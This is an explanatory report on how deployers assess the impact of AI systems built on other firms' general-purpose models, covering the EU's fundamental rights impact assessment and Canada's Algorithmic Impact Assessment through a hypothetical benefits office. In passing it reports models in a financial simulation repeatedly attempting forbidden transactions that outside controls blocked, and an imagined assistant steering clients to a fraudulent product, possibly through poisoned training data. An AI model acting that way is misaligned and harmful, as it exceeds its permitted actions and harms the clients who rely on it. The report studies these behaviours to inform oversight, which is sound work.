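# How deployers assess the impact of general-purpose AI models they cannot see inside

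## What is a deployer asked to predict, and what is hidden from it?

An impact assessment for an AI system is a structured forecast, normally made before use, of whom the system may harm, how, and what the organisation using it will do about that. The EU's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for some uses it lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Canadian federal departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), for automated decision systems. Both assessments are the job of the deployer, the organisation that uses the finished system on its own clients, staff or citizens and often built none of it. Many such systems now run on a general-purpose model, which is an AI model, such as a large language model, that can do many tasks and is used in many different products. The deployer may have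 a contract only with a vendor, which in turn has a contract with the firm that trained the model.

A hypothetical benefits office that handles 100,000 claims a year buys an assistant from a software company. For each claim, the assistant reads the form and attached letters, looks up the relevant rules, checks the claimant's income in a government register, and recommends approval or refusal with a short reason. A caseworker then decides. The software company did not train the language model that the assistant uses. It pays a large AI developer for access and sends the text of each claim to that developer's servers. Before the assistant handles its first real claim, the office has to write down what harm the assistant may do.

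### From the model provider to the claimant

In this example, the AI developer is the model provider, the software company is the system provider, the benefits office is the deployer, and the claimants are the affected people. EU law also calls the system provider a downstream provider because it integrates a model into its own product. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that model providers generally have the technical skill and resources, while system providers and deployers understand the setting in which the system is used.

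Real supply chains are longer and more complicated. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted a network of about 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 public documents. They call an organisation "upstream" of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and they call the recipient "downstream". Public documents leave out private deals, so a benefits office could not reliably work out its own supply chain from such a map.

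Parties further down the AI supply chain receive less information about the model. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff on a hiring system that runs on another firm's model, and traced what information each party gives the others under the AI Act. The model provider publishes a summary and gives the system provider a fairly high-level description of the model. The system provider gives the deployer the software and instructions for use. The deployer monitors the outputs and tells applicants the decision and what part the AI played in it. An applicant who wants an explanation has to ask the deployer, which may never have had any contact with the firm that trained the model.

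All of this would matter less if the model were single-purpose software. The developer of a credit-scoring model knows the task from the start, collects past loans with known results, and measures how often the model gets them right. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the AI Act's idea of accuracy suits such systems, which perform a fixed task under fixed conditions. A general-purpose model has no fixed task when the model provider releases it. The system provider sets the task later by writing instructions, such as "Recommend approval or refusal of a housing claim", and the model provider may never have tested anything close to it. Gardhouse and colleagues write that a model provider cannot fully anticipate risks that appear only once the model is used in a particular set-up with particular tools.

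### Why behaviour belongs to the whole system

Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. The first version did poorly, but an improved one did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, where, with different people around it, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

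*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "configuration drift" for one version of this problem, in which a test result goes out of date, or never applied at all, because something around the model differs from the tested setup. Many things can differ, including standing instructions, filters, document sources, tools, memory and the routing of requests between models. In the benefits office's case, the system provider chooses nearly all of them.

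Instructions alone can substantially change a model's test results. Most products send the model a "system prompt", which is a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. *Value Leakage* (2026) used one test of bias to compare Claude models with no system prompt against the same models with the prompt Anthropic publishes for its chat product. The published prompt cut the share of biased runs by more than half in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A plain instruction not to be biased reduced bias in Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but did little for 4.7, so an instruction that a system provider tuned on one release may have little effect on the next.

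Where information appears in a prompt also matters. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models the same demographic facts either in the system prompt or in the user's message. When the facts were in the system prompt, the models' descriptions of the groups were more biased, and their rankings of who should get a scarce resource could shift further. These are older models and the exact effects have surely changed, but the model provider, system provider and deployer can still each add a layer of instructions, and each may see only its own.

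The assistant in the benefits office also looks up rules before it answers, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that adding retrieved documents made unsafe answers more likely, even when the documents were harmless. One small model, Llama-3-8B, gave unsafe answers far more often with retrieved documents than without them. Safe documents accompanied 81.8% of the unsafe answers it gave with retrieval, but a large share is to be expected if most retrieved documents are safe. The reason for the increase is less clear, and *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) separates two possible explanations, harmful content and length of text, by changing one retrieval condition at a time.

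Access to tools can itself change how safely a model behaves. In a financial simulation, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models that could only write text with the same models able to execute transactions, and found different safety behaviour under identical prompts and settings. Outside controls sometimes blocked the harm while the models kept attempting forbidden actions, and a deployer that looks only at final results would miss those attempts. Because the study covered one simulated domain, it supports little more than testing the assistant with its register look-up switched on.

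Language is a clear example because the test is simple. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) put Swiss popular votes to several models in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of votes, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. An office with claimants in several languages therefore can't assume that a check in one language covers the others, though it might come close to doing so for some models.

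How claimants write can also affect a model's answers, though two studies that seem to disagree about this counted different things. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) placed each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots before a factual question and checked whether the answer varied with the person's identity. Some questions asked about eligibility for US government benefits and supplied every relevant fact. Two downloadable models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, answered differently depending on the person's ethnicity or gender, in some applications on more than half of the questions. But the study counted every question with a statistically significant difference, and with thousands of conversations a very small difference can be significant.

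In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite US consumer finance complaints in 36 styles. The models were told to keep every fact while varying the writer's apparent age, region, education and social status. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. The rate of monetary remedies differed by at most half a percentage point between groups, but two versions of the same complaint received different monetary decisions 2.6–6.3% of the time. One checking model flagged material changes of fact in 3.3% of the rewrites and another in 11.7%, but decisions remained inconsistent among the rewrites that neither flagged.

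The benefits office can't copy these numbers into its form. Priest told the models that only about 3% of complaints end in money, which wouldn't be true of claims at an office that approves most of them. The office may still see the same pattern of tiny gaps between groups alongside a fair number of individual decisions that depend on phrasing. The effect of the remedy also varied by system, as rewriting every complaint in one neutral style removed most of the education and status gaps in GPT-4o-mini but reversed two of the gaps in another system.

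### Who sees what

| Party | What it can see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training data, the model's internals, its own test results | Whether a recommendation was right, what the caseworker did with it, what happened to the claimant |
| System provider | Its own instructions, document store and tools; the model's outputs; whatever the model provider discloses | The training data and, with a closed model, the internals; daily practice in the office |
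| Deployer | Its cases, its staff, the affected people, the outputs | The model, and often the system provider's instructions |
| Claimant | Their own circumstances, the decision, an explanation if the office can give one | Nearly everything else |

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses an imagined incident to show how these differences affect an investigation. An assistant at a financial advice firm starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm can go through its logs, instructions and stored documents and rerun the parts it controls, but it cannot inspect the model. The model provider can check whether someone poisoned the training data. An outside regulator has only the harmful outputs and must infer a cause from them, with much lower confidence. The firm has logs and instructions that other deployers may lack.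 A benefits office that buys a finished product, for example, may start out closer to the regulator's position.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives commercial confidentiality as one reason users don't learn of risks from upstream, but adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks exist only where two suppliers' parts meet. For example, a model that reads 04/05 as April 5 is harmless until an office uses it with forms that put the day first, so neither firm has anything to disclose beforehand.

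The deployer also has knowledge that nobody upstream could get from the model. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of a Canadian child welfare agency, compares a language model's labels on case notes with the researchers' own and traces many of the mismatches to real ambiguity about what counts as relevant. In one case, a caseworker reluctantly mediated between separated parents who were often at odds, and it was unclear whether this was part of the service plan. Someone at the deployer has to decide what the right answer is before anyone can forecast how often a model will give it.

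### Levels of access

With **outputs only**, often called black-box access, a tester sends an input and reads what comes back. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so the tester has to run each input many times. If the assistant recommends refusing a particular valid claim 2% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one refusal in *n* runs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. The tester would need 149 runs on that one claim to have a 95% chance of seeing a refusal.

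With **outputs and probabilities**, the model also returns the probability of each possible answer, so in the simplest set-up one query would show the 2%. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) states more generally that such access allows more accurate estimates than sampling. The gain shrinks if the model writes out reasoning before it answers, because the probability of the final word then applies only to that line of reasoning.

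A tester with access to the **weights**, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model computes, can run the model on its own machines, keep it unchanged, and examine its internal states. A tester with access to the **training data** can see what the model learned from, for example whether it was trained on the current benefit rules or mostly on the repealed ones. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that an investigator may have the weights but not the data.

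Sources define "grey-box access" differently. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it to mean access to the deployment's logs, instructions and documents, but not the weights. *Expanding External Access* uses it to mean a limited view into the model itself, such as probabilities. A contract that grants grey-box access therefore needs to list what it includes. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators of the leading models had access only to outputs as of December 2025, and a benefits office has little reason to expect better terms than specialists get.

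Open weights help a deployer less than the term suggests. The version of Llama 3 that Kearney and colleagues tested has 70 billion parameters, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "refuse if the tenancy agreement is unsigned". *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) makes a similar point about such models in general, noting that their workings can be inspected but the networks are so complicated that the information is hard to use. Punzi and colleagues list extra evidence that open models make available, including analyses of which parts of a CV drove a score. Still, although anyone can download the weights of the models they tested, Kearney and colleagues found the bias by running thousands of conversations through the models and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

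### Three forecasts in one form

A deployer assessing the benefits assistant predicts what the model will recommend, what caseworkers will do with the recommendation, and what will then happen to the claimant. These predictions need different evidence, but a single line such as "risk of wrongful refusal: low" doesn't separate them.

Nevada has a real case similar to the invented office. Fortune (2024) reported that the state planned to use a Google system in unemployment benefit appeals, with a human making the final decision. According to Carson Now, the contract required that state workers find the system's rulings correct 90% of the time. In tests on old appeals, the system sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and missed documents, faults the agency says it has fixed. The required success rate and the test results both concern the output forecast.

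The argument in Nevada was largely about the staff forecast. Checking the tool's work can add 10 to 30 minutes, an agency spokesperson told The Nevada Independent, and state senator Skip Daly worried that staff would get comfortable relying on it. According to the technology reporter Okemwa, Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services argued that the state saves time only if the review is cursory. Neither critic had measurements, but the 90% figure doesn't show whether they are right. If ten rulings in a hundred are wrong, referees could let through anywhere from almost none to almost all of them, depending on how carefully they check.

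The number of people wrongly refused depends heavily on how often caseworkers overturn the assistant's recommendations, as some made-up numbers show. Suppose 70,000 of the office's 100,000 claimants are entitled to the benefit, and the assistant wrongly recommends refusal for 4% of them, or 2,800 people. The office wrongly refuses 280 people if caseworkers overturn nine in ten of those recommendations, and 2,520 if they overturn one in ten. The model is identical in both cases, so no test of the model could show which will happen.

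The 4% is also an average, and the rate could vary widely between groups. It could be 2% for 60,000 of the entitled claimants and 16% for the other 10,000, perhaps those who write in a second language, and the total would still be 2,800.

The consequence forecast starts with the people wrongly refused. One has savings, appeals and gets the money four months late, while another loses a tenancy in the second month. The model provider has no data on either of them, and the office will mostly hear from those who appeal. It cannot tell from its records whether a claimant who gave up was entitled to the money.

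## What does the EU's fundamental rights impact assessment require a deployer to know?

Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, the benefits office has to complete its FRIA before it first uses the assistant. The office could write most of the assessment's six elements from its own files. The exception is the element on "specific risks of harm", which requires the output, staff and consequence forecasts together.

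The duty doesn't apply yet. The EU had planned to start its rules for high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and hiring because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law says in its commentary *AI Omnibus* that some companies wanted the fundamental rights impact assessment removed altogether, and it welcomes the decision to keep it.

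### Who has to assess

Only some deployers of high-risk systems must carry out the assessment: bodies governed by public law, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to score people's creditworthiness or to price their life or health insurance. Systems for running critical infrastructure are exempt. The Act treats both scoring loan applicants and ranking job applicants as high-risk, but a bank must carry out an assessment only for the first. A city government would have to carry one out for both.

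An exemption for older systems could delay the FRIA requirement in practice. Under the European Union's 2026 regulation, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, later units of the same type and model carry no additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. An insurer could apparently buy a pricing system in 2029 and owe no FRIA for it if the vendor first sold that system in 2027. Public authorities have less room because the Act as adopted in 2024 requires them to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A significant design change ends the exemption, so a product built on a language model may lose it if switching to a new model counts as such a change.

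### The six elements

| Element | What the benefits office knows | What depends on the model or a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The processes in which the deployer will use the system | How it handles claims | The "intended purpose", which the system provider defines |
| (b) How long and how often it will use the system | 100,000 claims a year | Very little |
| (c) The people and groups likely to be affected | Who claims, and in which languages | Which of them the model treats differently |
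| (d) The specific risks of harm to those people | What a wrongful refusal costs a claimant | How often the model gets a claim wrong, and for whom |
| (e) How human oversight will work | Staffing, training, minutes per claim | The oversight measures in the instructions for use |
| (f) What the deployer will do if the harm occurs | Complaints, appeals, who can switch the assistant off | Whether a supplier can fix the fault |

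Even element (a) can be hard to complete. In *The FRIA is coming* (October 2026), Kumar reports from conversations with privacy and compliance teams that they can usually describe the model, the vendor and the use, but are much less certain what the system can reach once someone connects it to internal databases. This is one practitioner's impression, but the same question arises at the benefits office. The assistant checks incomes in a government register, and the office should find out whether the assistant can open only the claimant's record or also those of a former partner and the neighbours.

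Element (c) comes before (d) on the form, and the risks in (d) have to concern the groups listed in (c). An office will probably base its list on equality law, with entries such as age, disability and ethnicity. But a language model's output can also depend on how a person writes, as the studies of reworded complaints and chatbot conversations showed. The model may treat claimants who dictate their claims to a phone, or have a relative write them, differently from other claimants, and the office wouldn't find these groups in any statute. It can't complete (c) with much confidence until it knows something about how the model behaves.

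The 2026 amendments make it easier to look for such differences. A new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The deployer must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must also delete the data afterwards and give no other party access to it. The benefits office can keep a list of claimants' ethnicities to itself while it compares refusal rates, but the ban on access by others makes it harder to see how it could run test claims that mention a disability through a model on another firm's servers. Article 4a also does not require deployers to check for bias.

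For element (d), the deployer must take into account the information it receives from "the provider" under Article 13, chiefly the instructions for use. The provider is the software company that sells the finished system. The firm that trained the model has no obligation to the office under this clause, and the office learns what that firm knows only if the software company passes it on.

Article 27 also requires little evidence. None of the six elements requires a test, an error rate or a source for any claim. A deployer that reads the instructions for use carefully and lists plausible risks has arguably satisfied element (d), even if it does not know how often those risks will occur.

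### Borrowing an assessment, and sending it in

In "similar cases", a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on the provider's existing impact assessment. This is sensible for a small town that buys the same product as fifty other towns. But Article 27 doesn't define a similar case, and two offices with the same software can differ in ways that change the predicted impact.

Suppose the software company assessed its assistant at another office, where 5% of entitled claimants write in a second language. At the error rates from the earlier example, 16% for these claimants and 2% for the rest, the company would report an overall rate of 2.7%. At the benefits office, 10,000 of the 70,000 entitled claimants write in a second language, so the same assistant would have an overall error rate of 4%. If the benefits office copied the 2.7% figure, it would expect about 1,890 wrongful recommendations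 a year, but the actual number would be 2,800.

The assistant behaves identically in both places, so the office could correct the figure itself if the company's assessment gave the two rates separately, but not if it gave only a single average. Correcting it would be harder if the other office also used different standing instructions or a different set of documents, because then even the separate rates might not carry over.

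The deployer sends the completed template to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises AI products. Article 27 has no approval step, so the benefits office can launch without waiting for an answer. The authority that receives the form does not supervise the model, because according to the European Union's 2026 regulation, only the European Commission can supervise general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise deployers like the benefits office.

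If the deployer considers that any element has changed or gone out of date, it must update the information. This assumes that the deployer hears about changes made upstream.

The 2026 amendments also changed how the FRIA relates to the data protection impact assessment, which EU privacy law already requires for risky uses of personal data. Under the original wording, preserved in the European Commission's *Article 27*, the FRIA had to "complement" the data protection assessment where the two overlapped. A deployer may now refer to the relevant parts of that assessment or copy them into the FRIA. ECNL had feared that negotiators would let the data protection assessment replace the FRIA, but it accepts cross-references because the deployer must still assess fundamental rights before using the system.

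The Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the data protection and fundamental rights impact assessments in 64 pages. About five of those pages describe and analyse the AI system, while a long data protection part covers topics such as consent, storage limits, data transfers and rights of access. Much of that part helps the benefits office describe where a claimant's letters go, but it doesn't help the office estimate how often the model misreads them.

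### Chatbots, and deployers who become providers

Everything so far assumes that the assistant is a high-risk system. For uses such as benefits, this depends on the purpose the system's provider intended. Annex III of the Act lists systems intended for public authorities to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. The software company sells its assistant for that purpose, so the Act's high-risk rules apply, even though the underlying language model can also do other tasks.

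The software company can avoid the high-risk classification for a listed system only if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it just performs a preparatory task. The company, as provider, makes this judgement itself, but it must document its reasons and show them to authorities on request. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the benefits assistant probably still counts as high-risk. A tool that only sorts attached letters into tenancy agreements and payslips might be exempt, and the office would then not have to do a FRIA for it, even if a missorted letter could cost somebody a month's rent.

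Suppose the office buys no assistant, and a caseworker instead pastes a claimant's letter into a general chatbot and asks whether the person qualifies. The chatbot's provider did not intend it for benefits decisions, and its terms may forbid that use. On a plain reading, the chatbot is not a high-risk system, and nobody has to carry out a FRIA for this use. The claimant may be worse off than with the purpose-built product, which at least comes with instructions for use.

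The legal position changes if the office officially adopts the practice, for example by giving all caseworkers the chatbot with a standing instruction to recommend approval or refusal. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who makes an AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider. The office would owe a FRIA as deployer, and as provider it would have to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Article 25 gives no threshold for when a practice that began as one caseworker's shortcut becomes official enough to trigger these provider duties.

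The two other ways to become a provider are to substantially modify a high-risk system and to put one's own name or trademark on it. A public body could do the second almost by accident, since offices often give their software local names. A contract can allocate the resulting duties differently in the renaming case, so the office's lawyers would do well to check the contract before the office renames a system.

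A deployer that becomes a provider gains some rights to information. Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must cooperate closely with the new one and, where relevant, supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation. Any of these would help an ordinary deployer with element (d).

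But the duty does not apply if the original provider "has clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can presumably do this with a sentence in its terms of use. An office that builds its own tool on that chatbot would then have a provider's obligations but no right under this rule to the information it needs to meet them. It would be hard to justify building such a tool for benefit claims when a vendor offers a product made for the purpose.

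### The Commission's draft template

Once the Commission's template for the FRIA is final, deployers will have to use it to present this information. The Commission's AI Office published a draft questionnaire on 16 November 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the questions follow the order of the six elements, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights contributed to them. The Commission also plans a version that deployers can fill in online.

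A draft explanatory notice comes with it, giving guidance on which deployers must do the assessment, when they must do it, and how their duty relates to the provider's obligations. The last topic matters most for the benefits office, because element (d) depends on the provider's information and Article 27 does not specify what to do when that information is limited.

The public can comment until 15 January 2027, which leaves less than eleven months to finish the template before the duty applies. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems and took expressions of interest until 4 December 2026. If too many apply, it may choose among them to balance uses, types and sizes of deployer, and countries. The trials could be quite informative about bought-in models if the AI Office records where each answer came from, because the form itself doesn't show whether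 a "low risk" answer came from a test or a hunch.

Public authorities that want to begin earlier can use *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, which ECNL wrote with the Danish Institute for Human Rights. It covers the assessment in five phases and includes its own questionnaire.

### Where a rating of "low" comes from

Article 27 has no scale for rating risks, but two recent methods provide one. The first is a free desktop program from APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority. The deployer uses it to rate four risk indicators for each affected right, according to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026).

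The other method comes from Alessandro Mantelero, a law scholar in Turin. Mantelero (2024) discussed possible models for a FRIA in an article on the origins of Article 27. In May 2026, *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) set out a full method for people applying for EU research money, with one questionnaire for researchers, another for ethics reviewers and a worked case. The note is not official EU guidance, but its method is meant to match the AI Act. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), researchers rate likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numeric scores or averaging across rights.

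The ban on averaging is a good idea. If the benefits assistant barely affects privacy but sometimes leaves a family without rent money, a middling overall score would hide that harm. Avoiding numbers also has some merit, at least for severity, since nobody can say exactly how many times worse it is to lose a home than to have a payslip leaked.

Words work less well for likelihood. An official could reasonably call the likelihood "low" whether the assistant wrongly recommends refusal for 0.1% of entitled claimants or for 4%. With 70,000 entitled claimants, the first rate means 70 people a year and the second 2,800. A single rating could also hide a much higher error rate for second-language writers, because a rule against averaging across rights doesn't prevent averaging across people within one right.

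Both methods require the person filling in the form to supply the likelihood. The benefits office knows how many claims the assistant will handle and could measure how often caseworkers catch its mistakes. For the assistant's error rate, the office has to rely on the software company's documents, run its own tests or guess.

Researchers are often better placed than deployers to assess a model. A team that trains its own model can go back to the data when it can't answer a question, or change the design when it dislikes the answer. The AI Act also doesn't apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research, according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A deployer that applies the researchers' four-level scale to a product it bought lacks the access that would help it choose a level.

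### How well do deployers assess now?

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) studied this before the draft template existed. FRA (2025), published that December, draws on 38 interviews with providers and deployers of AI systems and with AI experts in five countries, including Germany and Ireland.

FRA concluded that many of those who develop, sell or use AI in high-risk areas do not know how to assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights systematically, and that awareness of the different rights at stake remains low. In the benefits office, data protection would be the obvious right to consider, because the office already has forms and probably an officer for it. The rights to social assistance and to an effective remedy are less obvious. The right to an effective remedy is undermined if the assistant gives a claimant the wrong reason for a refusal and the claimant bases an appeal on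 it.

Interviewees also relied on human oversight as a safeguard. This is understandable, since element (e) requires a description of it and a deployer can arrange it without asking any supplier. But a description of who reviews the recommendations is no evidence that the reviewers catch errors, because an office with careless caseworkers could still truthfully write that a human checks every case.

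The study's 38 interviews can show what kinds of gaps exist but not how common they are. The interviews ended before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and at the time no deployer had an official questionnaire. A good template may well fix part of the problem by listing rights that people forget. It would do less for an office that knows which right is at stake but lacks the error rate.

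A FRIA is also a self-assessment by an organisation that has usually already decided it wants the system, so someone outside the organisation has to be able to tell whether it was done carefully. FRA calls for oversight authorities to have enough funding, staff and technical support. They will need the technical support in particular, because an authority cannot check an entry of "likelihood: low" that comes with no data.

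### Element (d) for the benefits office

Suppose the instructions for use state that the assistant gave the right recommendation on 96% of test claims. The office's first attempt at element (d) might read like this:

> Risk: people entitled to the benefit are wrongly refused, especially those who write in a second language. Likelihood: low. Severity: high. Safeguard: a caseworker reviews every recommendation.

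The office can defend a severity rating of "high" because its appeal files show how long people went without money after a wrongful refusal, and its staff know how landlords respond when those people can't pay rent.

The "Likelihood: low" rating presumably comes from the 96% accuracy figure. Even if that figure holds for this office's claims, which is a generous assumption, 4,000 of 100,000 recommendations will be wrong. If all 4,000 are approvals of people who aren't entitled, nobody is wrongly refused. If all 4,000 are refusals of people who are entitled, caseworkers who overturn nine in ten would leave 400 people wrongly refused, and caseworkers who overturn one in ten would leave 3,600. On the evidence it has, the office can say that the assistant will lead to between zero and 3,600 wrongful refusals a year.

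The phrase about second-language writers is a reasonable guess, but the 96% accuracy figure neither supports it nor rules out something much worse. If all 4,000 errors affected the 10,000 entitled claimants who write in a second language, the assistant would wrongly refuse 40% of them and still be right on 96% of all claims.

Some of this uncertainty is easy to remove. Before signing anything, the office should ask the software company how many of its test errors were refusals, which the company presumably knows, and what languages the test claims were in, which it may know. The Act also allows providers to test high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market, alone or with prospective deployers. An office that joined such a trial would have figures from its own claims and caseworkers before it filled in the form. But the provider has to be willing to run the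 trial, and an office that buys a finished product is probably too late to join one.

Until it has such figures, the office could write a more honest entry:

> The likelihood of wrongful refusals is not known. The supplier's accuracy figure is compatible with anything from 0 to 3,600 a year, and the supplier has not broken it down by type of error or by language.

Article 27 allows the office to give this answer and then launch the assistant. The market surveillance authority would at least learn from the entry what to ask the software company.

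The software company can't answer everything either. It may see that the assistant does badly on claims written in a second language without knowing whether the model misunderstands the text or treats clumsy writing as a sign of a weak claim. These faults need different remedies, but it may be possible to tell them apart only by examining the model's training or internals. The European Union's 2026 regulation helps somewhat by requiring the software company to have a written agreement with the model's supplier. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the Act, even if the model is released under an open-source licence. The benefits office is not a party to that agreement, and Article 27 gives it no right to question the model provider itself.

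## How does Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment score what a department does not know?

Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) turns a federal department's answers into a score, whereas the EU's FRIA lets deployers describe risk in words. The score sets the project's impact level, from Level I (little to no impact) to Level IV (very high impact), and the level determines the safeguards the department must put in place. If the system runs on an outside firm's model, the department won't know some of the answers, and the way the AIA scores unknown answers can change the level.

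Federal departments must complete an AIA under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, an internal government rule that took effect in 2019. The Secretariat is the central agency that oversees how departments manage themselves.

### Which systems need an assessment

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers administrative decisions, meaning decisions that can affect a client's legal rights, privileges or interests. A system falls under the directive even if it only gives the officer making the decision a recommendation, a score or a summary of the file. Generative AI is treated like any other technology.

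One of the guide's examples is a system that reviews benefit applications and recommends approval or denial to an officer. The assistant in the hypothetical benefits office does this, so a federal department that bought it would have to complete an AIA. Another example is a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action. An EU office may not have to complete a FRIA when a caseworker uses a general chatbot this way, but in Canada the requirement depends on how the department itself uses the system.

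Systems that only apply clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18, are out of scope. The Canada Revenue Agency's systems are also out of scope because its own statute exempts it, which leaves a large gap, since the agency makes decisions about nearly every adult's taxes. Tests on sample data are out of scope too, but a pilot is in scope once its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

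The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* instructs departments to complete the AIA twice, first at the beginning of the design phase, so that the result can guide the rest of the project, and again before production, to check that the answers fit the finished system. Departments then publish the final results on the government's open data portal. They must also update the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

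### How the points add up

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what the questions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automation, vulnerable clients, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who developed and configured it |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether anyone can explain its outputs, whether it keeps learning |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The type of decision |
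| Impact | 20 | 52 | Rights, health, money, how reversible the decision is |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, sources |
| Total | 65 | 169 | |

The level depends on the score as a percentage of the maximum. Level I covers scores up to 25%, Level II 26% to 50%, Level III 51% to 75%, and Level IV 76% and above.

The system and algorithm areas together carry 32 of the 169 points, or 19%. A project with the worst possible answers in both areas and no points elsewhere would therefore be at Level I. This isn't unreasonable, because a model that no one can explain may do little harm if it only sorts office mail. As a result, though, facts about the model matter mostly when other answers have already brought a project close to the next level.

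What a department doesn't know about the model can affect other areas too. The impact area, for example, includes questions about how the system performs for clients with different personal characteristics, which the benefits office can't answer from its own files.

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department is doing to manage the risks. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, or 62, gets 15% off its raw risk score, while one that earns fewer gets no reduction.

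This deduction can have large effects. A raw score of 90 is 53% of the maximum, which puts a project at Level III. After the deduction the score is 76.5, or 45%, and the project is at Level II. The main requirements at each level, in the 2023 text of the directive, show what the department no longer has to do:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
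| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Explanation | General, published | With each refusal | With each refusal | With each refusal |
| Who decides | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
| Approval to operate | None | None | The department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

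A department that scores well on questions about consultation, audit trails and privacy can thus avoid the requirement that a human make the final decision. Some of those measures reduce risk. An audit trail, for instance, makes a wrongful refusal easier to trace, but it doesn't reduce the number of people the model refuses.

The government has since amended the directive. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed extending the notice requirement to Level I and requiring a senior official's approval at Levels I and II.

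### When the answer is unknown

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to answer every question so that the score can be accurate. If they don't know an answer, it tells them to select the option with the lowest score.

This rule is cautious on the mitigation questions, because a department that doesn't know whether its audit trail records the system's version gets no credit for it. But the rule is lenient on the risk questions, because a department that doesn't know whether anyone can explain the algorithm gets the same score as one that has checked and found it easy to explain.

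Suppose the benefits office is a Canadian federal department. Its answers about the project, the decision, the impact and the data come to 40 points, and true answers about the system and the algorithm would add 20. That makes 60 points, or 36% of the maximum, which puts the project at Level II. If the software company won't answer questions about the model, and each unanswered question gets the lowest score, zero, the total is 40 points, or 24%. The project then drops to Level I, and the office no longer has to commission a peer review or explain to claimants why it refused their claims.

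The example is somewhat extreme, because the office would know at least some of the answers, such as who in the department is accountable for the system. But a project near a boundary can drop a level with far fewer unknown answers. A score of 44 is just enough for Level II, and losing two points would put the project at Level I. Risk questions are worth up to 2.6 points on average, so a single unknown answer could be enough to lower the level. The system and algorithm areas together are worth 32 points, which is less than the width of a level, so unknown answers in those two areas can lower a project by one level at most.

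The Secretariat's instructions give no reason for the rule, but the reason may be timing. A department may not have chosen a system yet at the beginning of the design phase, and if every unknown answer got the highest score, many harmless projects would start at Level III or IV. The department could later replace its guesses with facts in the second AIA.

That would work fairly well for a system the department builds itself. But a department that buys its system may know hardly more about the model just before launch than it did at the start, and the same rule applies both times it completes the assessment.

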